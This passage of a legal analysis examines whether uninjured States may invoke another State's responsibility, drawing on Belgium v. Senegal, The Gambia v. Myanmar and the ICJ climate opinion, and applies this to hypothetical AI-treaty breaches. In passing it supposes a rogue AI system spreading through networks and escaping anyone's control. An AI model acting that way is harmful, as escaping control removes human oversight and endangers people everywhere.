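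The Commission has to move the topic to its active programme and appoint a rapporteur before work can begin. Its study of peremptory norms took seven years, from 2015 to 2022. At that pace, States would have no agreed conclusions on obligations erga omnes before the early 2030s.

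## How treaty parties without injury gained standing

In version 3, A, B and C have all joined the treaty that caps training runs. C can therefore complain about A's breach without arguing that A owed its duty to the whole world, because Article 48(1)(a) covers duties that a State owes to a smaller group. In 2001 it was still unclear whether an uninjured party could take such a complaint to court if the treaty did not expressly allow it. The ICJ has since held that such a party can do so under the Convention against Torture and the Genocide Convention. In November 2026 it also ordered reparation at the request of an uninjured State.

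### Duties owed to a group of States

Article 48(1)(a) sets two conditions. The wrongdoer must have owed the duty to a group that includes the complaining State, and the duty must exist "for the protection of a collective interest of the group". Lawyers call such duties obligations erga omnes partes, Latin for "towards all the parties". The group is usually the parties to a treaty, although the International Law Commission accepted that customary law could also create such a group.

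For the second condition, the Commission required an arrangement that goes beyond the bilateral relations of its parties, such as a regional system for protecting human rights. Belonging to the same treaty is not enough by itself, so C gains no claim when A fails to protect B's embassy. The arrangement may also be meant to benefit outsiders, as when several States agree on standards to protect a people.

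A treaty's own text can give standing to parties that have suffered no loss, as an early case shows. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued together. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, allowed all four claims, even though Italy and Japan could show no financial loss, and awarded damages to France alone. The Treaty of Versailles expressly allowed any interested Power to bring such a case, and all four had merchant fleets that might use the canal. Few later treaties grant standing so explicitly.

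### Belgium v. Senegal

The ICJ first allowed a claim based solely on a collective treaty interest in a case about Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. A Chadian commission of inquiry estimated that his government had killed about 40,000 people. After his overthrow he settled in Dakar, Senegal, where victims filed a complaint in 2000. The Senegalese courts held that they could not try him for acts committed abroad.

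Other victims had gone to the Belgian courts. In 2005 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Habré's arrest, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. A court in Dakar refused to rule on the request, saying he had immunity as a former head of State. Senegal changed its laws in 2007 so that it could hold a trial, but then delayed, citing the cost. Belgium sued Senegal in February 2009 under the UN Convention against Torture. The convention requires a State where a suspected torturer is present to investigate and, if it does not extradite him, to submit the case to its prosecutors.

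Senegal objected that none of the victims had been Belgian when the alleged crimes took place. Belgium argued that it could sue anyway because, as a party to the Convention, it could demand that every other party comply. It also claimed to be an injured State under Article 42(b)(i), saying it was in a particular position because it had opened its own criminal proceedings and asked for Habré's extradition.

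The Court accepted the first reason in paragraphs 68 to 70 of its judgment of 20 July 2012. The Convention's stated purpose is to make the struggle against torture more effective throughout the world, and the Court inferred from this that the parties share an interest in preventing torture and in denying torturers impunity. The duties to investigate and prosecute apply wherever the crime occurred and whatever the nationality of the suspect or the victims, so every party has an interest in ensuring that the State where the suspect is living performs them. The Court concluded that each party owes these duties to all the others.

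The Court then had to explain why a shared interest gave Belgium a right to sue. It said that the common interest "implies" that each party may claim the cessation of another party's breach. It added that if a State needed a special interest, in many cases no State could make the claim. That is plausible for torture, since when a government tortures its own citizens, as often happens, no foreign State is injured in the ordinary sense.

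The Court accepted Belgium's first argument, so it did not decide whether Belgium also had a special interest. That left open whether a State becomes specially affected by opening its own investigation. A ruling that it does might have helped a government that had begun to prosecute a foreign AI company. The Court also did not have to decide whether Belgium could seek reparation for Habré's victims, because Belgium had asked only that the Court find a breach and order Senegal to end it. The Court found that Senegal had breached both duties and ordered it to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A special court in Dakar sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

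The judgment also limits how far back a party may complain. Belgium joined the Convention in 1999, and the Court allowed it to challenge Senegal's conduct only from that year. If C joined the AI treaty after A had begun an illegal training run, C could probably complain about the part of the run after it joined.

### The objections in 2012

Three judges disagreed with the majority's reasoning on standing. Xue Hanqin and Serge Sur, the judge ad hoc Senegal had chosen, voted against admitting Belgium's claims. Leonid Skotnikov voted to admit them despite his disagreement.

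Xue accepted that every party has an interest in compliance, but argued that a party could bring a case only if the Convention gave it that right. She also objected to the use of the obiter dictum in *Barcelona Traction*, which did not concern who could sue under a treaty. Sur likewise found nothing in the Convention that gave every party a general right to take another to court. Skotnikov pointed out that the majority had cited no case in which a State had sued over such a treaty merely because it was a party.

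Xue and Skotnikov also argued that if the drafters had meant every party to police every other, they would hardly have made both of the Convention's complaint procedures optional. One State may complain about another to the Convention's supervisory committee only if both have accepted that procedure, and a State may exclude the ICJ's jurisdiction when it joins.

This objection is weaker than it looks. An optional procedure limits where a State can be held to account, but it need not limit to whom the State owes its duties. A State that has accepted neither procedure still owes its duties to the other parties, which may invoke its responsibility through diplomatic channels. Xue's criticism of the word "implies" is harder to answer. The majority relied on the Convention's purpose and on the gap that would exist without a right to sue, the kind of gap the Court had left open in *South West Africa*.

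### Australia's case against Japanese whaling

Two years later the ICJ decided *Whaling in the Antarctic* without discussing standing. Australia argued that Japan's permits to kill whales for scientific research did not meet the conditions of the 1946 whaling convention. Some of the hunting took place in waters off Antarctica that Australia claims, but Australia told the Court that it was suing to uphold a collective interest, not as an injured State. Japan did not contest Australia's right to sue on that basis, and in March 2014 the Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

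The case is weak authority because nobody argued the point. It is still useful to C because the parties to the whaling convention, unlike those to the treaties on torture and genocide, plainly had commercial interests of their own. The convention's preamble refers to the orderly development of the whaling industry as well as to the conservation of whales. The parties to an AI treaty would probably have similarly mixed motives.

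### The Gambia's right to sue Myanmar

On 11 November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its army's operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The Gambia is a small West African State with no direct stake in the treatment of the Rohingya. The case was the first under the Convention brought by a State that did not claim to be injured, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

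In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), Myanmar argued that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim States that had backed the case. Only States may bring cases to the ICJ, so the argument, if correct, would have ended the proceedings. The Court rejected it because The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights, and the organisation's support did not change that. C could similarly accept money and lawyers from a coalition of worried governments.

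The Court followed *Belgium v. Senegal* on standing. All parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing and punishing genocide, so any of them may invoke another's responsibility without showing a special interest. The victims' nationality was irrelevant, and the Convention's clause on the Court's jurisdiction did not restrict which parties could bring a claim. This time the vote was fifteen to one, and the majority included Claus Kress, the judge ad hoc Myanmar had chosen.

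The Gambia also made a specific complaint before it sued. It had not expressly mentioned the Genocide Convention in its speeches at the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019, but on 11 October 2019 it sent Myanmar a diplomatic note that set out its position in legal terms. Myanmar did not reply in the month before the case began, and the Court treated that silence as evidence that Myanmar rejected the claim. C should first send A a similar note that names the duty and the breach. Article 48(3) applies the notice requirement of Article 43 to non-injured States too.

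### Why Bangladesh did not have to sue first

Myanmar also argued that even if any party to the Genocide Convention could complain, the rights of uninjured parties were subsidiary to those of a specially affected one, so Bangladesh had to come first. More than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, and a State that must shelter so many people might well be specially affected under Article 42(b)(i). But Bangladesh had joined the Convention with a reservation that let a dispute go to the ICJ only if all the parties to it consented. In Myanmar's view, The Gambia was being allowed to bring a case that the State with the strongest claim could not bring.

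The ICJ accepted that Bangladesh faced a large influx of refugees but held that this did not affect the right of the other parties to assert the common interest. It therefore did not need to consider Bangladesh's reservation. The result is consistent with Article 48 of the ILC Articles, which does not require a non-injured State to wait for an injured State to act.

The rule also has a practical purpose, because the State that a breach hurts most may depend on the wrongdoer. Bangladesh, for example, needed Myanmar's cooperation to send refugees home and had signed an agreement with it on their return. In version 3, a party whose hospitals run on models from A's laboratory might suffer most from an unsafe run and still keep quiet for fear of losing access to them. C, which doesn't depend on those models, could complain in its place.

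The ruling does not settle what happens when an injured State and an uninjured treaty party want different things. Suppose A's breach injures B, and B accepts a share of A's technology as a settlement while C, which is uninjured, still wants the run stopped. Longobardo (2021) examined how to coordinate such claims in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests*, before the 2022 judgment, but their coordination remains unclear. B can give up its own claim to reparation, but the Court's reasoning about Bangladesh suggests that B cannot give up C's interest in compliance.

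Judge Xue dissented again. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue*, Xue (2022) called the proceedings "in essence, a collective lawsuit" and thought that The Gambia's action raised fundamental issues despite its stated purpose. Her concern is understandable because the court was built for disputes between two States. A government accused under a treaty with 150 parties could face a series of claims from States with little at stake, each seeking a different remedy. So far, few governments have used this right, probably because such a case is expensive and damages relations with the accused State.

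*Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (Kress, 2022) considers, as a point of terminology, whether The Gambia was an "injured State" or a "non-injured State", given the concept of *préjudice juridique*, or legal injury. On a broad understanding of that concept, breaking a duty is itself an injury to every State to which the wrongdoer owes it. C would then be injured in version 3 from the moment A exceeded the cap. But the ILC Articles use "injured State" more narrowly, and the label affects the right to take countermeasures, an issue that Kress noted was not before the Court.

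### The 2026 judgment

The Court heard the merits in January 2026, with eleven other States intervening on the interpretation of the Convention. One of them was Belgium, the applicant in the Habré case, according to *ICJ*, a case page kept by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), delivered on 19 November, the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in northern Rakhine State during its 2017 military operations. The Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reported that this was the first time the Court had held a State responsible for committing genocide. The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians acting alongside its forces, to punish those responsible and to preserve evidence. It rejected the claim that Myanmar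 had directly and publicly incited private people to commit genocide.

Six judges dissented from the finding of genocide, but the narrow vote does not show that they doubted The Gambia's right to seek remedies. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies proof of intent as the main disagreement. The dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations for the army's conduct.

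The Court considered The Gambia's standing to request remedies separately from its right to bring the case. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court held that The Gambia could seek remedies for the Rohingya although it was not an injured State. The remedies included restitution and, for damage that restitution could not repair, compensation, both for the benefit of the Rohingya as a group and of its individual members.

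### What a non-injured State may claim

This holding closely matches Article 48(2), which lists everything a non-injured State may claim: cessation and guarantees of non-repetition under Article 48(2)(a), and reparation "in the interest of the injured State or of the beneficiaries of the ..." under Article 48(2)(b). Belgium needed only the first part of the list, while The Gambia needed both because stopping would not repair what Myanmar had done to the Rohingya.

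The right to seek reparation for others had the weaker legal basis in 2001. The International Law Commission admitted that Article 48(2)(b), which sets out this right, involved a measure of progressive development. A State that relied on it before 2026 could expect its opponent to object that it was not yet law. That objection will now be much harder to make, at least under the Genocide Convention, because the ICJ has granted such a claim in a binding judgment.

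A State that seeks reparation for others may have to show that it is acting in their interest. The Commission saw little difficulty if the injured party was a State, because its government could say what it wanted. It acknowledged that other cases might be harder and offered no solution. The Gambia had asked from the start for reparation that included the safe and dignified return of the Rohingya and respect for their citizenship, as the ICJ recorded in 2022. By the time of the merits judgment, the ICJ listed representatives of Rohingya organisations among The Gambia's delegation. Their presence is sensible evidence of whose interest the applicant is serving, but it is hard to see who could represent everyone an AI program endangers.

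Myanmar must now help Rohingya refugees to return safely, voluntarily and with dignity. It must report to the Court within two years on the steps it has taken and on compensation where restitution falls short. The Court has not yet set an amount. In *Repairing a Genocide*, Moffett (2026) notes that no earlier reparation scheme had explicitly based eligibility on a State's commission of genocide, and warns that turning the ruling into real redress will be much harder.

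The early reactions support that warning. A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the judgment unjust and stressed that it was not unanimous, according to *To było ludobójstwo. Jest reakcja władz po wyroku haskiego trybunału*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the Court had exceeded its powers and interpreted the law expansively. His quoted remarks did not single out standing, but China is one of the two leading AI powers and is unlikely to welcome a treaty that lets any party bring it before the ICJ and seek remedies for others.

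### The cases against Israel, Syria and Germany

Other governments have used the same reasoning. South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention on 29 December 2023 over the war in Gaza, as JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* reports. Israel denies the allegations, but it did not contest South Africa's standing when the Court considered interim orders in January 2024. The Court has not ruled on the merits, and the last written pleading is due on 22 May 2029.

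Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria in June 2023 under the Convention against Torture, mostly over its treatment of its own nationals. That November the Court accepted provisionally that both had standing as parties to the Convention, and ordered Syria to prevent torture.

Nicaragua's case against Germany, filed in March 2024, extends the idea to a State accused of helping. Nicaragua alleges that Germany supported genocide in Gaza by supplying Israel with arms, and failed in its duty to prevent it. Germany denies this, and the Court declined to order interim measures in April 2024. If the claim succeeds, uninjured parties to an AI treaty might bring a similar case against a State that knowingly supplied chips for an illegal training run. They would still need to identify a duty in the treaty that the supplier had broken.

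### C's claim under a treaty on AI

In version 3, C can make much the same argument as Belgium and The Gambia. The cap applies to all parties, A cannot observe it towards B while breaking it towards C, and each party has an interest in the others complying.

A's best reply is that the ICJ was interpreting humanitarian treaties. In 1951 the Court said that parties to the Genocide Convention "do not have any interests of their own" and share only the treaty's high purposes, and it repeated this in *Belgium v. Senegal*. An AI cap, by contrast, is partly a bargain between competitors, and B may have joined mainly out of its own interest in stopping A from getting ahead.

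C could answer that a treaty can serve individual and collective interests at once. The Commission's example for Article 48(1)(a), a nuclear-free zone, improves the security of each State in it. *Whaling* also offers some support, but its value is limited because Japan did not address standing. C would do better to rely on the AI treaty's stated purpose. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the opening passage about extinction would help C show a collective interest, although it weakens a claim under Article 42(b)(ii).

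Article 48(1)(a) would be most useful for breaches too small to injure every party. If an accounting error put A 1% over the cap, C could still demand, as a non-injured State, that A stop the run and correct its accounts. C would also have standing if A filed its safety reports a year late, provided the reporting duty protects the parties' common interest and is more than an administrative formality.

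Drafters could remove most of the doubt by stating in the treaty that each party has a legal interest in every other party's compliance and may invoke responsibility for any breach. Urs notes that a State's right to invoke responsibility may come from the terms of a multilateral treaty. With such a clause, C would not have to argue about what a common interest implies, but it would still need a separate clause giving a court jurisdiction.

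The table compares The Gambia's remedies with those C could seek as a non-injured State. The entries for version 1 are based on the assumption that A owes a duty of prevention to the international community as a whole.

| Claim | The Gambia v. Myanmar | C in version 3 | C in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation | Myanmar must end its continuing breaches | A must stop the oversized run and admit inspectors | A must supervise the laboratory properly, and halt the run if nothing less is enough |
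| Guarantees of non-repetition | Myanmar must guarantee that the violations will not recur | Regular inspection of A's datacentres | A licensing law with independent testing |
| Restitution for others | Safe return of the refugees | Deletion of the model, if A trained one in breach | Little to restore while nothing has happened |
| Compensation for others | Due where restitution is not possible, amount not yet fixed | Only for proven losses | None until somebody suffers damage |
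| Reparation for the claimant itself | None | None, unless C is also injured | None, unless C is also injured |

C would have difficulty getting evidence in either version, since A's laboratory would hold most of the records. In its 2026 judgment, the Court drew factual inferences more freely against Myanmar because Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and did not cooperate, though the Court did not reverse the burden of proof. C could ask a court to do the same if A refused to produce its training logs. But the Court also had satellite images, witnesses and detailed UN reports in the Myanmar case, and C would need comparable material before a court would infer much from A's refusal.

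But The Gambia waited seven years for its merits judgment, and A could train and release several generations of AI systems in that time. The Court ordered interim protection for the Rohingya much sooner, 73 days after The Gambia applied. If C had a treaty that allowed it to ask, it might get a similar order before the end of a long training run.

### Why version 1 is different

Version 1 has no AI treaty, but C could look for a collective duty in treaties that A has already joined. If A's army used a model to develop a biological weapon, for example, any party to the Biological Weapons Convention could probably complain under Article 48(1)(a). Under a human rights treaty, C could also complain that A was endangering the lives of its own citizens, even though they are not C's nationals. The Gambia was able to bring its case over the Rohingya, who were not its nationals either. C would still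 have to show that a 2% risk breached A's duty to protect its citizens.

The genocide and torture cases also concerned identifiable people. About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine before the 2017 operations, and the Court could establish what had happened to them and order Myanmar to let the refugees return. In version 1, A owes its duty for the benefit of everyone alive, and nobody has yet suffered the harm that the duty is meant to prevent. C can ask for cessation on their behalf, but it cannot show a court any loss they have suffered, so the Court's 2026 reparation order does not help C.

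The ICJ's approach to the prevention of genocide may not fill this gap. The 2026 judgment confirmed that a State must act once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, and may not wait until the genocide is complete. But in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Court had held that a State breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. A could argue by analogy that it has a duty to reduce the 2% risk but would not breach it until the catastrophe began. On Jutta Brunnée's reading, the climate opinion does not require actual harm. For version 1, C should therefore base its case on the climate opinion and use the genocide judgments mainly to show that a State without any injury may bring a case.

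## Whether the duty to prevent global AI risk is owed to all States

In Version 1, C has no AI treaty to rely on and no loss of its own. C's most promising argument is that A owes the duty of prevention to the international community as a whole, so any State may invoke a breach under Article 48(1)(b). The ICJ accepted such an argument for greenhouse gas emissions in July 2025. C would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning covers a dangerous AI program.

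### The holding on the climate

The climate case began when law students at the University of the South Pacific persuaded Vanuatu's government to seek an advisory opinion through the UN General Assembly. Courtoy reports in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* that 132 of the Assembly's 193 members co-sponsored the request. The International Court of Justice answered unanimously, as it had in only four of its 28 earlier advisory opinions.

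The International Court of Justice addressed who may complain in paragraphs 439 to 443 of its advisory opinion on climate change. It observed that certain rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system", may produce obligations erga omnes, and that all States have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". From this it concluded that States owe to everyone their duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gases, in particular the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.

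The Court then quoted Article 48(1)(b) and held that any State may invoke responsibility when another State breaches such a customary duty. It limited non-injured States to the remedies in Article 48(2), which do not include reparation for themselves.

The International Court of Justice also said that a State must end a breach and not repeat it, whether or not the breach has caused harm, and that ending it may require the State to revoke its own laws or administrative measures. If the holding applied to AI, C could therefore ask A to withdraw a licence that A had granted to the laboratory without a proper assessment, although C could not claim money for itself.

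An advisory opinion can clarify customary rules that bind States, although the opinion itself is not binding. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, points out that customary climate duties continue to bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement. Customary duties would likewise bind A if it refused to join a treaty on AI.

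### The authority behind it

The holding gives every other government a claim against a State that neglects its climate duties, but the Court cited very little to support it. Urs notes that the Court's only authority on common goods was a passage in the International Law Commission's (2022) commentary to its conclusions on peremptory norms, where the Commission said that certain rules on "common spaces, in particular common heritage regimes", may produce obligations erga omnes. The Commission had in turn relied on a 2011 advisory opinion.

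The advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) came from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Among other questions, it addressed what liability a State bears when it sponsors a company to mine the Area, which is the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not specify who may claim compensation if the mining causes damage, so the Chamber suggested candidates, including coastal States and the international authority that manages the seabed. In paragraph 180 it added that each party to the Convention "may also be entitled to claim compensation", because duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the Area have an erga omnes character.

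The Chamber did not explain why they have that character. It referred to Article 48 of the ILC Articles, which does not establish that a State owes any particular duty to everyone. The Court thus cited the Commission, which had cited the Chamber, which had cited the Commission's earlier work. No passage in this chain cites a government that had made such a claim. Urs adds that, while working on guidelines published in 2018, members of the Commission disagreed about whether States owe the duty to protect the atmosphere to everyone.

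The 2011 opinion is also an awkward precedent for version 1. Under the Convention, a sponsoring State is liable only if damage has occurred, a requirement the Chamber recognised as an exception to the general law. Its remark therefore concerned compensation after an accident, whereas C wants to complain about a danger. The Chamber seemed willing to let each party claim compensation, but the ICJ has since held that a non-injured State cannot claim reparation for itself. The two positions are compatible only if the Chamber meant compensation for damage to the seabed or sea, which a State would claim on behalf of others.

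The wording became broader at each step. The Chamber referred to two places, the high seas and the deep seabed. The Commission referred to common spaces in general, and the Court to common goods, which need not be places. C's argument depends on this last change, because human survival is not a space but may be a common good. The Court did not explain why it changed the term, so it is hard to tell how much it meant by the change.

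### Critics and defenders of the opinion

Urs accepts that the Court had relied on common interests before, but objects to extending that reasoning from treaties to customary law. In the torture and genocide cases, the Court had inferred a right to sue from the purpose of a particular treaty. Customary law has no text whose purpose a court could interpret, so in her view the Court could not simply infer the same right there. She also points out that the General Assembly had not asked about non-injured States, and she expects governments to become more reluctant to let the Court decide environmental disputes.

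Judge Yusuf criticised the Court for not saying which States are injured. According to Jackson and Paddeu, he also criticised it for not distinguishing the States that had contributed most to climate change from those that suffer most. Courtoy explains that the Court considered the rules on responsibility to be the same for every State whose rights another has violated. It took differences between States into account only when it described their duties. An island State that may disappear can therefore complain along with every other State, but the Court did not say whether it counts as injured.

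Jackson and Paddeu are more favourable, although they too find the reasoning underdeveloped. They write that scholars had broadly anticipated the result and that two of the Commission's rapporteurs on State responsibility, Arangio-Ruiz and Crawford, had supported it. They also suggest that it can be reconciled with the older cases, because all States have a common interest in a duty that concerns a common good, and a State often cannot perform such a duty towards one State at a time. On this reading, the Court applied its earlier tests without naming them.

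Urs has a good point about the Court's reasoning, but it weakens the result less. If a State owes a duty to nearly two hundred others, it is natural that any of them may ask it to perform that duty. It is harder to show that the duty is owed to every State, and the Court's authority is weakest on that point. Even so, only Judges Tladi and Yusuf discussed these duties in their individual opinions, and they objected to other things. A State would probably lose if it told the ICJ today that it owed its climate duties only to its neighbours, but if it said the same about AI, it could argue that the Court has never considered the matter.

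### An argument for AI in four steps

C could put its case as follows:

1. A State owes a duty to the international community as a whole if the duty protects a global common good.
2. Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a global common good.
3. The duty of prevention requires A to take due care that its AI laboratories do not cause such a catastrophe.
4. A therefore owes that duty to the international community as a whole, and any State may invoke A's responsibility if A breaches it.

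No court has accepted this argument, and no State appears to have made it. No published scholarship seems to apply erga omnes reasoning to catastrophic AI risk either. The closest work, by Druzin and colleagues, describes a gap in the literature on the prior question of whether international law obliges States to address AI as an existential risk at all. It addresses what States must do rather than which other States may complain. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, draws lessons from the International Criminal Court on enforcing a ban. C would have to build its case largely from the law on the climate and the sea.

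### Which rules about common goods count

The first premise goes further than the Court did. The Court said that "certain" rules about common goods "may" produce obligations erga omnes, and Jackson and Paddeu infer that a link to a common good is necessary but not sufficient. The Court did not explain what else a rule needs. It was also unclear about the climate treaties. It first described the parties' obligations in general as owed to all the other parties, then mentioned only the "main mitigation obligations".

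Some limit is surely necessary, because otherwise a State that reported its emissions in the wrong format would have wronged every other State. C can repair the premise by adding the two older tests. A State would then owe a duty to all other States if the duty protects a common good, important rights depend on it, and the State cannot perform it towards one country at a time. This version is narrower than the Court's language and easier to defend. A's duty to supervise a laboratory that could cause a worldwide catastrophe would still qualify, because billions of lives may depend on it and the same safeguards protect every country. C could complain if A never assessed the system, but probably not if A published its assessment a week late.

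### Whether human survival is a common good

A's obvious objection to the second premise is that a worldwide catastrophe would consist of many national ones, with B and C each suffering deaths on their own territory. If a storm destroys houses in ten countries, each has suffered its own loss, and nobody would say that the storm had damaged a common good. The atmosphere and the high seas are different because they belong to no State.

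C could answer that climate change also does much of its damage on national territory, through heatwaves, floods and droughts. The Court singled out the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which by definition includes harm inside other countries. As the Institut de Droit International recalls, the ICJ had already said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that States must ensure respect for the environment of other States and of areas beyond national control. So harm to a common good may also be harm to each State on its own territory.

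A would reply that greenhouse gases cause this harm by changing an atmosphere that all States share. An AI catastrophe might have no such shared medium. A rogue system could spread through computer networks, but the cables and servers have owners, and most servers are on some State's territory. An engineered disease would spread from person to person.

Whether A or C is right depends on why the atmosphere is a common good. If it is a common good because no State owns it, A is right and human survival is not one, but if it is a common good because no State can protect its own share of it, C is right. C cannot keep its own climate stable while the rest of the world heats up, and it cannot keep itself safe from an AI system that nobody controls. If A supervises its laboratory well, every country benefits and A cannot exclude any of them. Economists call such a benefit a public good, as distinct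 from a commons such as a fishery, where each boat's catch leaves less for the others.

The International Court of Justice used both "common goods" and "commons" in paragraph 440 and defined neither. A broad reading of these terms is stronger in principle, because the Court relied on the common interest of States and did not mention ownership. But the text gives some support to a narrower reading, because the Court first made a broad remark about common goods, then drew its conclusion directly from a narrower one about environmental commons.

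The kind of catastrophe also matters. A could describe a disaster that killed one person in ten as the sum of national losses. Extinction would be harder to describe that way, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and they are not yet citizens of any State. The Court said that States must protect the climate for present and future generations, so it did not limit the common interest to people now alive. Extinction is therefore C's best scenario for showing that the duty is owed to all States, although it was C's worst for showing that C was specially affected.

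C also has to explain where the category ends. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from the United States to much of the world, but few lawyers would say that the United States owed every State a duty to regulate its mortgage lenders. A computer virus can also cross most borders within hours. C could limit its premise to dangers that threaten the lives of a large part of humanity, which would exclude a recession and most computer viruses. But the Court has not drawn such a line, and A could fairly ask C for its legal basis.

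### Whether shared benefits weaken the common interest

A might concede that survival is a common good but deny that States have a common interest in restraining its laboratory. The laboratory's next system might discover medicines that C's hospitals need, and A might claim that these would save 20 million lives, more than the expected loss of 16 million in the earlier illustration. Some governments might then want the laboratory to go ahead, and A would argue that an interest cannot be common when States disagree about it.

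The climate is a useful comparison because fossil fuels, like AI, have brought great benefits. They supplied most of the energy for industrial growth, and many countries still depend on them. The Court nevertheless found that all States have a common interest in protecting the climate. It took account of each State's capabilities and level of development in considering how much care the State must take, but these differences did not change to whom the State owes that care.

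The benefits of burning coal go mainly to those who burn it or buy the power, while a new medicine could help people everywhere. But benefits matter mainly when a court decides what due care requires. Version 1 assumes that A has taken less care than the law requires, so a court would already have considered the medicines before it found a breach. Other States may still gain from A's carelessness if it speeds up the research. That gives them a motive to stay silent, but they keep their legal interest in A's compliance, just as a State that imports cheap steel keeps its legal interest in protecting the climate.

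In most cases, States do not have to choose between the benefits of AI and protection from its dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, lists both among the aims of global AI governance: the broadest possible access to the benefits, particularly for poorer countries, and preparation for any existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The two aims conflict sharply only if stopping the run is the only way to reduce the danger enough. A would then have its best opportunity to show that the supposed common interest is divided.

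### Whether the holding is confined to the environment

The third premise is the weakest. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty of prevention extends beyond environmental and physical harm, and the 2025 holding does not settle this because the Court was discussing greenhouse gases. The Court extended the duty to the climate by reasoning that the climate system is "an integral and vitally important part of the environment" (quoted in Courtoy). That reasoning does not apply to an AI system, which is not part of the environment.

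Some AI catastrophes would nevertheless damage the environment, such as a nuclear war that an AI system provoked or an engineered organism that destroyed crops and wildlife. If C could show that these disasters made up most of the 2% risk, it could rely on the existing law with little extension. But a disease that killed only people would leave forests and oceans intact, and C may not be able to predict which disaster an uncontrolled system would cause.

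C could also rely on the reason the law protects the environment. The Court described the environment as "the foundation for human life" and said the health and well-being of present and future generations depend on it. It would be odd if A owed every State a duty to protect the air people breathe but no duty to avoid killing those people. A would answer that States have, over many decades, accepted a duty to protect the environment but have accepted no comparable duty about AI. The law often protects some interests before others that are just as important, and judges are not free to fill every gap.

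The limits of the holding may help C because they fit the structural test, under which the reach of the harm determines who may complain. The Court did not say that States owe the duty of prevention to everyone in all circumstances, and a distant State would have no claim over a smelter whose fumes reached only one neighbour. C would still have to show that the duty applies to harm from AI.

Human rights law offers a way around this problem. Some participants in the climate proceedings argued that the Court had already recognised certain human rights duties as obligations erga omnes, and the 1970 list in *Barcelona Traction* gives them some support. If Druzin and colleagues are right that the right to life obliges States to regulate dangerous AI, C could combine the two arguments and complain that A is endangering its own citizens. C would not need to prove that A owes human rights duties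 to people abroad, because the safeguards that protect A's citizens would protect C's too. Once again, though, the duties on the 1970 list mostly concern deliberate abuse rather than carelessness.

The climate opinion does apply directly if A's laboratory burns gas to power its datacentres. Courtoy notes that the Court considered all activities that contribute to climate change through emissions, including both consumption and production. C could therefore invoke A's responsibility if A failed to take due care over the laboratory's emissions. But A could remedy that breach by requiring the laboratory to use solar or nuclear power, and the laboratory could still train exactly the same system.

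### The lack of an AI treaty

The climate treaties make the customary duty much easier to apply, though they did not create it. The International Court of Justice held that the treaties and State practice under them inform the customary duty, and that a State that complies with the treaties probably complies with custom to a large extent. A State outside the treaties may meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate in this way, Courtoy explains, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate.

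Under the Paris Agreement, a critic can ask whether a government's plans are consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. No treaty gives C a similar standard for AI. C has no agreed maximum risk to compare with A's 2%, and no list of tests that the laboratory should have carried out. This makes it harder to prove that A broke its duty, even if every State is entitled to complain.

A could also argue that governments have not agreed on an AI treaty because they do not regard the risk as a common concern. C could reply that the Court discussed customary law first and then the climate treaties, without making one depend on the other. C's reply describes the text accurately but understates the treaties' influence. Almost every State had belonged to the climate regime for decades, so nobody in the proceedings could plausibly deny that States shared an interest in its subject.

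The record on AI is shorter. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Druzin and colleagues note that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on world leaders in January 2024 to manage the "existential threat" of uncontrolled AI development. According to Opinio Juris, the UN General Assembly and UNESCO have also adopted recommendations on AI. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, sees "significant convergence" in different jurisdictions' concerns about catastrophic risks.

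C could use all of this as evidence, but the evidence has gaps. The first dangers on ICT4Peace's list are cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons, whereas the 2% risk comes from loss of control. Governments may agree about cyberattacks and weapons but not about loss of control. They may also regard a danger as serious without accepting that each of them owes the others a legal duty to guard against it.

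### The lack of a scientific consensus

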